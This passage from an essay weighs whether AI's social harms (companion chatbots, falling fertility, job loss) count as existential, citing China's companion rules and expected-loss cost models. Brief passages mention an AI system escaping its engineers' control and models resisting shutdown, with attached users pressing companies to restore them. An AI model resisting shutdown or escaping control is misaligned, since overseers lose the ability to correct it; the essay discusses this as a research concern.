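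Providers may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the details. Users must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and the service must let them leave when they ask, without trying to keep them talking. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also shut a service down.

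Doubao and Qwen, China's two biggest consumer AI apps, responded quickly by ending the feature that let users build their own AI characters. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), some people mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, others were angry at losing what they had come to see as a lover, and some parents were relieved. But ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around such characters. Smaller apps also kept operating, so adults in China who want an AI partner can evidently still find one.

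Officials didn't say that the rules were meant to raise the birth rate. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that their aims are the healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. An official mentioned possible harm to minors, threats to information security, risks to health and ethical problems, but spoke well of using the technology for childcare and to keep elderly people company.

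Reporters and analysts are the source of the link between China's crackdown on AI companions and birth rates. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal and The Economist for the view that concern about births was one of Beijing's core motives. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Journal that the authorities don't want large numbers of people leaving the marriage market for chatbots. He imagined a China three or four years on in which 15 million women have no children because their partners are chatbots.

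They are probably right that officials were thinking about birth rates, since China has spent years trying to persuade people to have more children. But a government worried only about addiction, suicide and political control would have written much the same rules, so we can't tell the motive from the text.

Sheehan's scenario would also affect China's population less than it might seem. 15 million is 5% of the country's roughly 300 million women of childbearing age. If 5% of women had no children and would otherwise have had the average number, a fertility rate of 1.0 would fall to 0.95. The effect would be larger if the 15 million were mostly in their twenties, but China's rate had already fallen to about 1 for other reasons.

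### How long would extinction take?

A simple formula shows how a population changes when fertility stays the same for a long time:

N(g) = N₀ × (TFR ÷ 2.1)^g

Here N₀ is the starting population, TFR is the total fertility rate, and g is the number of generations. At a TFR of 1.5, for example, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before (1.5 ÷ 2.1). The table uses a starting population of 8.2 billion and a generation length of 30 years.

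| Fertility rate | Change per generation | Years to 100 million | Years to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −14% | 860 | 2,650 |
| 1.5 | −29% | 390 | 1,210 |
| 1.0 | −52% | 180 | 550 |

The formula leaves out the age of the population. The world has many young people who haven't had children yet, so its population will keep growing for some decades even with fertility below replacement. That would delay the dates but wouldn't change the overall conclusion much.

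At 1.5 births per woman, the population would shrink by about 1.1% a year. F&D (2025), the magazine of the International Monetary Fund, notes that Moldova, the fastest-shrinking country this century, has lost about 1% of its population a year since 2000. The Black Death reduced the population of Western Europe by at least 4% a year.

Kak's forecast is possible by this arithmetic but needs extreme assumptions. For the population to reach 100 million in 2300, the whole world would have to drop to a fertility rate of about 1.3 now and stay there. Reaching it by 2380 would take a rate of about 1.45. The current American rate is about 1.6. Kak credits the figure to demographers he doesn't name, and other demographic work points to a much larger population. *Immer weniger Babies*, by asator, reports a rough projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears of 16 million births a year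 in 2300, down from a peak of 146 million in 2012. If people lived to 80, that many births would mean a population of at least 1.3 billion, more than ten times Kak's figure.

A population of 100 million would still be far from extinction. About 5 million people were alive ten thousand years ago, according to Literary Hub's *After the Spike*, and they had no writing and little medicine. Not every decline would make people worse off, either. The demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue that a rate of around 1.5 children per woman may give people in rich countries the highest living standards, because fewer workers share the same capital. Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, says in Population Connection's *Experts* that it is absurd to fear a shortage of workers and a shortage of jobs at the same time. His objection applies to anyone who treats falling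 births and mass automation as separate economic disasters, but it doesn't address the worry that one causes the other.

The slowness of the process matters more for the comparison with other dangers. Even at a fertility rate of 1.0 children per woman, which no continent has reached, the population would take 550 years to fall to 10,000. If every couple stopped having children tomorrow, some of today's babies would probably still be alive in the 2140s. Low fertility therefore can't cause human extinction within a century, let alone within the decade that Hubinger was talking about.

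The formula also shows that AI would account for little of the danger. Suppose fertility would have settled at 1.5 everywhere without AI, and AI lowers it by a tenth, to 1.35, which would be a very large effect. The population would then fall to 10,000 after about 925 years instead of 1,210, so AI would have hastened an extinction that was already coming.

### Would low fertility last for centuries?

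Geruso and Spears (2026) make the most careful case that it could, in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. The usual fertility rate can mislead because it falls when women postpone having children and recovers when they have them later. Geruso and Spears therefore look at how many children women born in the same year have over their lifetimes. Wherever this number has fallen low, it hasn't recovered. More women have no children, and those who become mothers have fewer.

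Government incentives look more successful than they are for the same reason. A bonus for new parents may lead couples to have a child this year instead of three years from now, so births jump, but the couples have no more children than they had planned. Singapore has set aside close to S$7 billion (about $5.5 billion) for marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, the lowest on record. Coercion hasn't had a lasting effect either. Births in Romania soared in 1967 after the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu suddenly banned most abortions, but then sank again. Geruso and Spears conclude, in a passage quoted by Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), that no society has treated very low birth rates as a priority and then restored replacement fertility for good.

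That is a good reason to expect low fertility for the next few decades, and it puts the burden of proof on people who assume a rebound. It is weaker evidence about the next few centuries. Rich countries have been below replacement for about fifty years, which is less than two generations, and extinction would take at least eighteen generations. Fertility would have to stay below replacement in every country through every change in religion, politics, technology and fashion over that time.

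Small groups with large families are the most likely to reverse a long population decline. In an invented example, the world's 8.2 billion people have a fertility rate of 1.5, except for a million who have a rate of 3 and whose descendants keep that rate. After about 390 years, the majority would have shrunk to around 100 million and the minority would have grown to the same size. The total would fall to about 200 million and then rise.

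Real groups with high birth rates don't always retain their children or keep having large families. With a fertility rate of 3, a group has to retain at least 70% of its children to grow. The mostly Catholic province of Quebec had a fertility rate of about 4 in the late 1950s and less than 2 by the early 1970s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only very religious societies to sustain even 1.8. But extinction would require every high-fertility group to give up large families, with no new one taking its place. The Amish have roughly doubled in number every twenty years for decades, and most of their children stay. Because they limit their use of modern technology, they would also be among the last people to form romantic relationships with chatbots.

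Population decline could also remove some of its own causes. Smith points out that if ageing countries could no longer pay pensions, old people would depend on their children again, and fertility would probably recover.

Longer lives would delay population decline but not stop it. If everyone lived twice as long but had no more children, the population would be about twice as large for any given number of births. At a fertility rate of 1.5, this would delay the decline by about sixty years, but each generation would still be smaller than the last. Only an end to death from old age, or many more years in which people could have children, would change that trend. New reproductive technology, such as artificial wombs or eggs grown from skin cells, could help people who want children and can't have them, but it would have little effect on births among people who don't want children unless governments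 began raising children themselves.

Some coverage of a 2025 paper has made the danger seem much nearer. In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, published in PLOS One, Diane Carmeliza Cuaresma and colleagues calculated that a population needs about 2.7 children per woman, not the replacement level of 2.1, to be reasonably safe from dying out. The higher figure allows for chance. Some women have no children, some children die before adulthood, and some families have only boys, so a lineage can end even when average fertility is at replacement.

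Random variation in family size matters a great deal to a family or an isolated village but hardly at all to a species of billions. If family sizes vary at random, the number of children in a generation typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. For a community of 100, that is 10 people, or 10%. For 8.2 billion, it is around 90,000, or about a thousandth of one percent. The 2.7 threshold would matter for humanity only if the population had already shrunk to a few scattered settlements.

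Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that a smaller population might not survive a disaster that a larger one could, such as a pandemic or an asteroid strike. Low fertility could therefore make other extinction risks worse over several centuries. People would also have a few hundred years to notice the decline and decide whether it was a problem.

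## Should social and psychological harms be called existential?

People who agree that low fertility would take many centuries to end the species, if it ever did, can still disagree about whether to call it an existential threat. Much of the argument over loneliness, lost work and fading skills is also about what counts as existential.

A harm can be very serious without being existential. Genocide, for example, isn't existential by Bostrom's definition. The label still matters because it can influence who studies a harm and how drastic a response the public will accept.

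### Reasons to keep the word narrow

Most of the social harms researchers have measured look reversible. Regular ChatGPT users who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely, and firms that have stopped hiring young people could start again. Some harms are permanent for the person who suffers them, as when a teenager dies by suicide after months of confiding in a chatbot. On Bostrom's grid, that death is terminal for one person, not for humanity.

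If "existential" applied to every harm, the word also couldn't help anyone set priorities. People already use it loosely, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The AI researcher Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who takes extinction seriously, has used "catastrophic risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues would use the term mainly for extinction, which would be clearer but would leave out a permanent global dictatorship.

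Another objection is that governments can use the language of emergency to justify coercion. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. Its examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The paper also cites a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after adjusting for the size of the disaster. Governments may also take more powers when a rescue is already going badly, so the study doesn't prove that the powers caused the additional deaths.

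Cremer and Kemp are mainly worried about responses to dangers such as engineered viruses and rogue AI. The problem could be worse for harms to love and family, because a government would have to interfere in private life to prevent them, as Ceaușescu did with his abortion ban in Romania. China's rules on AI companions require companies to step in when a user seems suicidal, which they can do only by monitoring users' conversations. That may be justified, but a state that believed human love was at stake could go much further. This is a reason to be careful with the word "existential", but it doesn't show that the word is inaccurate, since a danger can be existential and still tempt governments to abuse their powers.

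Finally, loneliness and lost work deserve action whether or not they are called existential. Governments created unemployment insurance without needing to argue that unemployment threatened human survival. Linking these harms to extinction may not help a campaign either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, unstable relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for advocacy organisations, and they were studying what moves the public, not which danger is greatest.

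### Reasons to widen it

Societies need working institutions to prevent catastrophes, and social harms can weaken those institutions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI was already weakening institutions before ChatGPT came out. They use Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which might lead the countries involved to build and use worse weapons.

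One of their examples is the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. If both sides believe they are in a race, they may cooperate less and skip safety precautions, even if neither intends any harm. Another is the power of technology companies. In 2021, during a dispute over an Australian law that would make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that has trouble making a company pay for news might also have trouble making it switch off a dangerous AI system. These examples are good reasons to say social and political harms can raise existential risk, but they don't make the harms themselves existential.

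Another argument for the wider use is that if people call a loss existential only after proving it permanent, the warning will come too late to be useful. In Greaves's example of a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent, the subjects learn the truth years too late. Kulveit and colleagues likewise fear that people will object to losing influence only when it is too late to reverse the loss. However, almost any loss might turn out to be permanent, so anyone giving such a warning should at least name a specific obstacle to recovery, such as a police force that no longer needs human officers.

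The third argument is that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harms can build up unnoticed. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". Her accumulative hypothesis gives researchers who study social risks and those who study existential risks a reason to work together, and she wants safety researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligence might fail. The two groups can also share methods. Work on making models interpretable, for example, began with concerns about social risks and now helps researchers look inside advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Kasirzadeh would also combine her sector-by-sector monitoring with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

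Emotional attachment to chatbots is an example of a problem that both AI ethics and AI safety could miss. A researcher in AI ethics might study whether attachment harms the user, and a researcher in AI safety might study whether a model resists being switched off. Neither would necessarily ask whether millions of attached users would resist on the model's behalf. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some of them grieving for a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o didn't pose an existential risk, but a company might face the same pressure to restore a model that did.

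*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) tried to measure the divide between AI ethics and AI safety by having an AI model score how far each of 3,555 papers from the two fields engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged, 59 papers as serious attempts to bridge the fields and 32 as outright attacks. But the 95.4% includes a lot of ordinary specialisation, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score for engagement, and a study of bias in hiring software has no particular need to discuss AI takeover.

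In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Researchers are less divided than these figures suggest, since 51% of those with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects.

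Even so, Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that not all social harms have existential implications. Her case for joint research would be just as good if everyone used "existential" narrowly, because researchers can share data and methods without agreeing on what the word means.

### Who decides what humanity could lose?

Cremer and Kemp raise a more basic objection, that the standard definitions of existential risk depend on the values of the people who wrote them. Both were working in the field, at university institutes devoted to humanity's future and the risks to it, when an earlier version of their paper came out (Cremer and Kemp, 2021).

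Nobody can say what threatens humanity's "potential" without some idea of what that potential is. According to Cremer and Kemp, the field has mostly relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that technologically enhanced descendants could have far better lives than ours, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. These beliefs help explain why Bostrom's scheme counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and as equals.

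Ord leaves the meaning of "potential" more open. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants from the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order is backwards, because people can't tell which futures to avoid in the meantime until they have decided which ones would be bad.

Cremer and Kemp also object that a small group is making these decisions for everyone. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results, and fewer still would accept the version that maximises total well-being. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view can be correct, but they think it's risky to rely on one such view when the decisions affect everybody.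 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint about wealthy countries. It argues that misinformation, which was already a serious problem in Kenya before chatbots, would do much more damage in the global South, and asks whose livelihoods people have in mind when they rank existential risk first.

This criticism supports a broad use of "existential" more than Cremer and Kemp perhaps intended. If humanity's potential is whatever people value most, somebody who thinks love and family are the point of life can say that losing them everywhere, for good, would be an existential catastrophe. A transhumanist and a priest would disagree about what humanity has to lose, and Ord's wording doesn't favour either. But people's values determine only how severe the loss would be, and it is a question of fact whether it would affect everyone and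 whether people could recover from it.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what makes a future good. They would also put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They call the question "Is this an existential risk?" naive and would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what routes. That question is more useful for researchers. It doesn't cover permanent tyranny, but researchers can also ask how much a process adds to the likelihood of tyranny, and by what routes.

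### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

If talk of extinction takes attention away from other problems, people who care about loneliness or unemployment have an incentive to call those existential too. The complaint that it does became prominent in 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A British House of Lords committee similarly warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers.

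Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps. In their reconstruction, critics say that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies keep public discussion on future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The critics conclude that these effects distract people from the harm AI is doing now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people.

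They found little support for any of the four. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are influential because they have money, and tobacco and energy executives used their influence to play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they accept there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up a model's training data, which someone worried about takeover might consider useless.

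One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The larger problem is that much of the team's evidence shows only that attention to present harms has held steady or grown. Attention could still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can address this by comparing people who have just read about extinction with people who haven't.

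*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how significant they would be. Only the third experiment included all three measures.

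Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they may have distracted people from immediate harms, lowering the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, which had more participants.

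In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Few of them can have been thinking like Parfit, who thought losing the whole human future would be far worse than any other loss. But people can't express on a ten-point scale that one outcome is a million times worse than another, so the ratings can't show whether they believe it.

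The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or unemployment, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they also reveal little about institutions. A survey respondent can give both kinds of risk high ratings, but a legislator has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Gilardi says in a University of Zurich press release that public debate shouldn't be "either-or", but people setting budgets often have to choose between the two.

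In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles that reported harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception. Another 14.2% covered "cognitive" risks, including over-reliance on AI and damage to mental health, and only 7.2% covered existential risks. The model's labels were only moderately accurate, and the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item. Still, a subject covered in about 7% of the articles seems unlikely to have crowded out the rest.

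The evidence on politicians and donors is less clear. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives three examples of the influence of existential concerns: Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, more than $600 million in funding for the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. These examples show that fear of extinction can attract money and votes, but not that other causes lost any. A donor who gives to prevent extinction might otherwise have given to something unrelated to AI.

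California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed several bills on deepfakes, which Swoboda and colleagues take as a sign that politicians haven't forgotten present harms. They also mention President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. To test the charge properly, researchers would need to follow budgets and legislation over time. They could check, for example, whether foundations that began to fund work on extinction then cut grants for work on bias.

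### Three classes of harm

Much of the dispute over the word "existential" would go away if people distinguished harms that are existential from harms that raise existential risk. A harm is existential if it alone permanently deprives humanity of its future, or of most of what would have made that future good. A harm raises existential risk if people could recover from it but it makes such a loss more likely. Other harms may be grave but fall into neither category.

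Cremer and Kemp would call Ord's similar line between risks and risk factors arbitrary. In their view, a "direct" risk is just one that someone can tell a complete-sounding story about, and the story of how AI would kill everyone is far from complete. They have a point about directness, but the distinction here depends on the final state, not on how many steps lead to it. By this test, a nuclear war whose survivors could rebuild would raise existential risk without being existential itself. That doesn't make it a lower priority, since such a harm could add more to the total risk than some dangers that might kill everyone outright.

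Almost anything might change the odds of catastrophe slightly, so the middle class needs a lower limit. The relevant quantity is

ΔR = P(E | H) − P(E | not H)

where E is an existential catastrophe, H is the harm, and everything else stays the same. To use invented numbers, a harm that raised the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 6% would clearly belong in the middle class, and one that raised it from 5% to 5.0001% would not be worth including. Nobody can measure these probabilities so precisely. But anyone who says that a harm raises existential risk should be able to name the catastrophe and explain how the harm makes it more likely.

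Gradual disempowerment would be existential once complete, at least if the institutions that no longer needed people also neglected their interests. This hasn't happened, and the job losses of 2026 shouldn't be called existential just because they might lead to it. Evidence that a heavily automated country could recover would make disempowerment look more like a harm that raises existential risk than one that is itself existential. An example would be voters overturning a policy that the country's AI-run ministries and largest companies supported.

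Damage to public trust in evidence plausibly belongs in the middle class of harms, those that raise existential risk without being existential themselves. If faked voices and videos led people to doubt genuine warnings, a government could lose several weeks at the start of an engineered pandemic. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly people act on official flood or outbreak warnings in places with more and less fabricated material. If they found no difference, the damage would still be grave, but the case that it raises existential risk would be much weaker. The loss of trust would itself be existential only if it ruined life almost everywhere and every attempt to restore trust failed.

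Loneliness caused by AI companions is a grave harm, but on present evidence it is not existential and does not make an existential catastrophe more likely. It would make one more likely if heavy users became much less willing to cooperate in an emergency, or if their attachment stopped a company from shutting down a dangerous system. It would be existential only if it left people in every country unable to form close relationships, even after years without AI, and unable to teach their children how. Collecting evidence of that would take at least a generation, so researchers who consider it a real possibility should now start following children who use AI companions.

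## How can such different harms be ranked against one another?

A grave harm that is already under way can deserve more effort than an existential one that will almost certainly never happen. The standard way to compare them is by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10, the same as losing $10 for certain.

The comparison needs a common unit. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year, in which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health counts as a fraction. The same unit can cover harms that don't kill anyone, such as unemployment. If people judged a year of unemployment to be 20% worse than a year in work, five years of it would be equivalent to losing one life-year. The 20% is a value judgement, and a lot of the disagreement about loneliness and unemployment is about what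 such numbers should be.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose AI could kill all 8.2 billion people, each of whom would otherwise live another 40 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also uses the round figure of 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Suppose also that AI is certain to put 180 million people out of work, each losing one life-year, and to damage the relationships of 820 million people, a tenth of humanity, each losing 0.2 life-years.

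| Harm | Life-years lost | Chance of extinction with the same expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 328 billion | |
| Job loss | 180 million | 0.055% |
| Relational harm | 164 million | 0.05% |

The last column is the loss from each social harm divided by 328 billion. On these inputs, extinction from AI is a larger expected loss than the unemployment if its probability is above about one in 1,800. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is about seven times that threshold, and the median AI expert's 3% is more than fifty times it.

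The thresholds depend on the inputs. If the job losses were ten times as bad, the first threshold would rise to 0.55%, and the superforecaster should then rank unemployment above extinction. The order of the two social harms means very little, since a small change to either guess would reverse it.

### The worst risk and the best use of more effort

People deciding where to give money or time need to know how much good a little more effort would do, which doesn't depend only on how big the problem is. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the expected loss is 16.4 billion life-years, about 91 times the loss from unemployment. But suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes that cost the same. The first would prevent a tenth of the harm from unemployment, saving 18 million life-years. The second would cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, saving 3.3 million. The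 government should choose the first, although extinction is by far the worse risk. The second would have to cut the risk by about 0.0055 percentage points to do as much good.

The difference here is tractability, meaning how much a given effort reduces a risk. A closely related factor is how much other people are already doing. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* combines both with the size of the problem:

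good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Solvability is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort. Neglectedness is high when current effort is small, so an extra dollar increases that effort by a larger proportion.

Accounting for how neglected each problem is can put extinction ahead again. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year helping displaced workers and $1 billion preventing extinction from AI, and that doubling each budget would achieve the results above. The extra spending would save 180 life-years per million dollars if it went to workers and about 3,300 if it went to preventing extinction, or 18 times as many.

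The reason to favour neglected problems is that people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. But a problem may also be neglected because nobody can do much about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent it, partly because many scientists think doing so is too hard. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight, and that even a quick look at the work would be better evidence.

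A problem's score also depends on how broadly people define it. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems look better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks better than global health. Similarly, "chatbots that encourage suicidal teenagers" would look far more solvable than "relational harm", so a fair comparison needs problems of similar breadth.

The urgency of a harm depends on whether the same effort to address it would work as well later. Engineers have to align a dangerous system before it escapes their control, whereas a government can still help unemployed workers a year after they lose their jobs, though less effectively. Recoverable harms can have deadlines too, since a skill can be harder to revive after the last people who know it retire.

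Reversibility matters because people can correct some mistakes but not others. A government that underestimated loneliness for a decade could change its policy and help most of those affected. If it underestimated the risk of extinction and extinction followed, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. This is a reason to take extra care over irreversible harms, but that extra care should be limited because the 328 billion life-years already include everything the people killed would lose.

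### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of people. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of output per head.

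In Jones's model, people split their income between consumption and making AI safer for ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or ceases to be a danger. His main case makes these assumptions:

- The risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption.
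- People not yet born count for nothing.

The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of future life measured in years of present consumption. With a cautious η of 0.01, a δ of 1% and a V of 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, which makes s about 1.8%. In the main case extra spending is much more effective than that (η is about 0.28), and the best share is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

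Jones then changed the assumptions one at a time. The answer fell to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and rose to 29.5% if people also cared about a future generation as large as the present one. It rose slightly, to 16.9% a year, if the danger was five years away, and fell to 10.2% if the danger was twenty years away. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, which gave an average answer of 8.1%. The answer was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

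Even 1% of American output is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Spending 15.8% would come to about $4.9 trillion, and alignment researchers probably couldn't use that much. But the cost could also include income lost by slowing AI down, just as most of what Americans gave up during the pandemic was economic activity.

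The inputs about effectiveness are the weakest. Nobody knows whether spending a year's output would remove half of the removable risk or almost none of it. The result also depends heavily on the starting risk. If Jones's other main assumptions hold, the best amount to spend is zero once the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% was for the period to 2100, which is about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, so someone who accepts that median and Jones's other assumptions should spend nothing.

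Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a higher figure than Jones does for low estimates of the risk. They calculate that a planner who accepted the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts that AI will kill everyone, would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. Their figure is what it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk completely, whereas Jones's is what to spend when money can only reduce it. Growiec and Prettner also report that actual spending on AI safety is close to 0% of world output, and cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

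In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case with more concrete policies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose a decade of American spending on vaccines, protective equipment, nuclear diplomacy, AI safety research and other measures. They put the cost below $400 billion and assume that the spending would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Valuing a life at $7 million and discounting by 7% a year, they estimate the benefit to Americans at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to those already alive.

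Their assumption of 0.1 points is a judgement that they defend only briefly. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The calculation is therefore a better argument for preparing for catastrophes in general than for putting AI first.

### Counting people who haven't been born

The invented example counts only the life-years of people alive today, and the total is far larger if future people count too. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. With lives of about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. He called this estimate conservative because it leaves out other planets and minds that run on computers.

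Bostrom concluded from this that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok", and he accepts that other moral aims exist. By his figures, though, unemployment and loneliness would matter almost entirely for their effect on existential risk.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts this argument's moral assumptions for the sake of discussion but disputes its arithmetic. He objects first that Bostrom considers risk over the whole billion years, while people today can affect it mainly in this century and perhaps the next few. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per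 century. Many of those most worried about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

The second mistake, according to Thorstad, is to ignore other dangers. People who survive AI could still die in a later pandemic or war. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people would shrink to an expected 4 billion. Third, the population may not stay near a billion. If fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman, Geruso and Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

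*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, draws a surprising conclusion from the second point. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. Getting through this century is worth v ÷ r, counting all the centuries that may follow. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is therefore worth

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one extra century.

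The next table applies these views to the programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. It assumes that 25 billion future people would live 80 years each.

| Who counts | Life-years at stake | Life-years saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 328 billion | 3.3 million |
| Also 25 billion future people | 2.3 trillion | 23 million |
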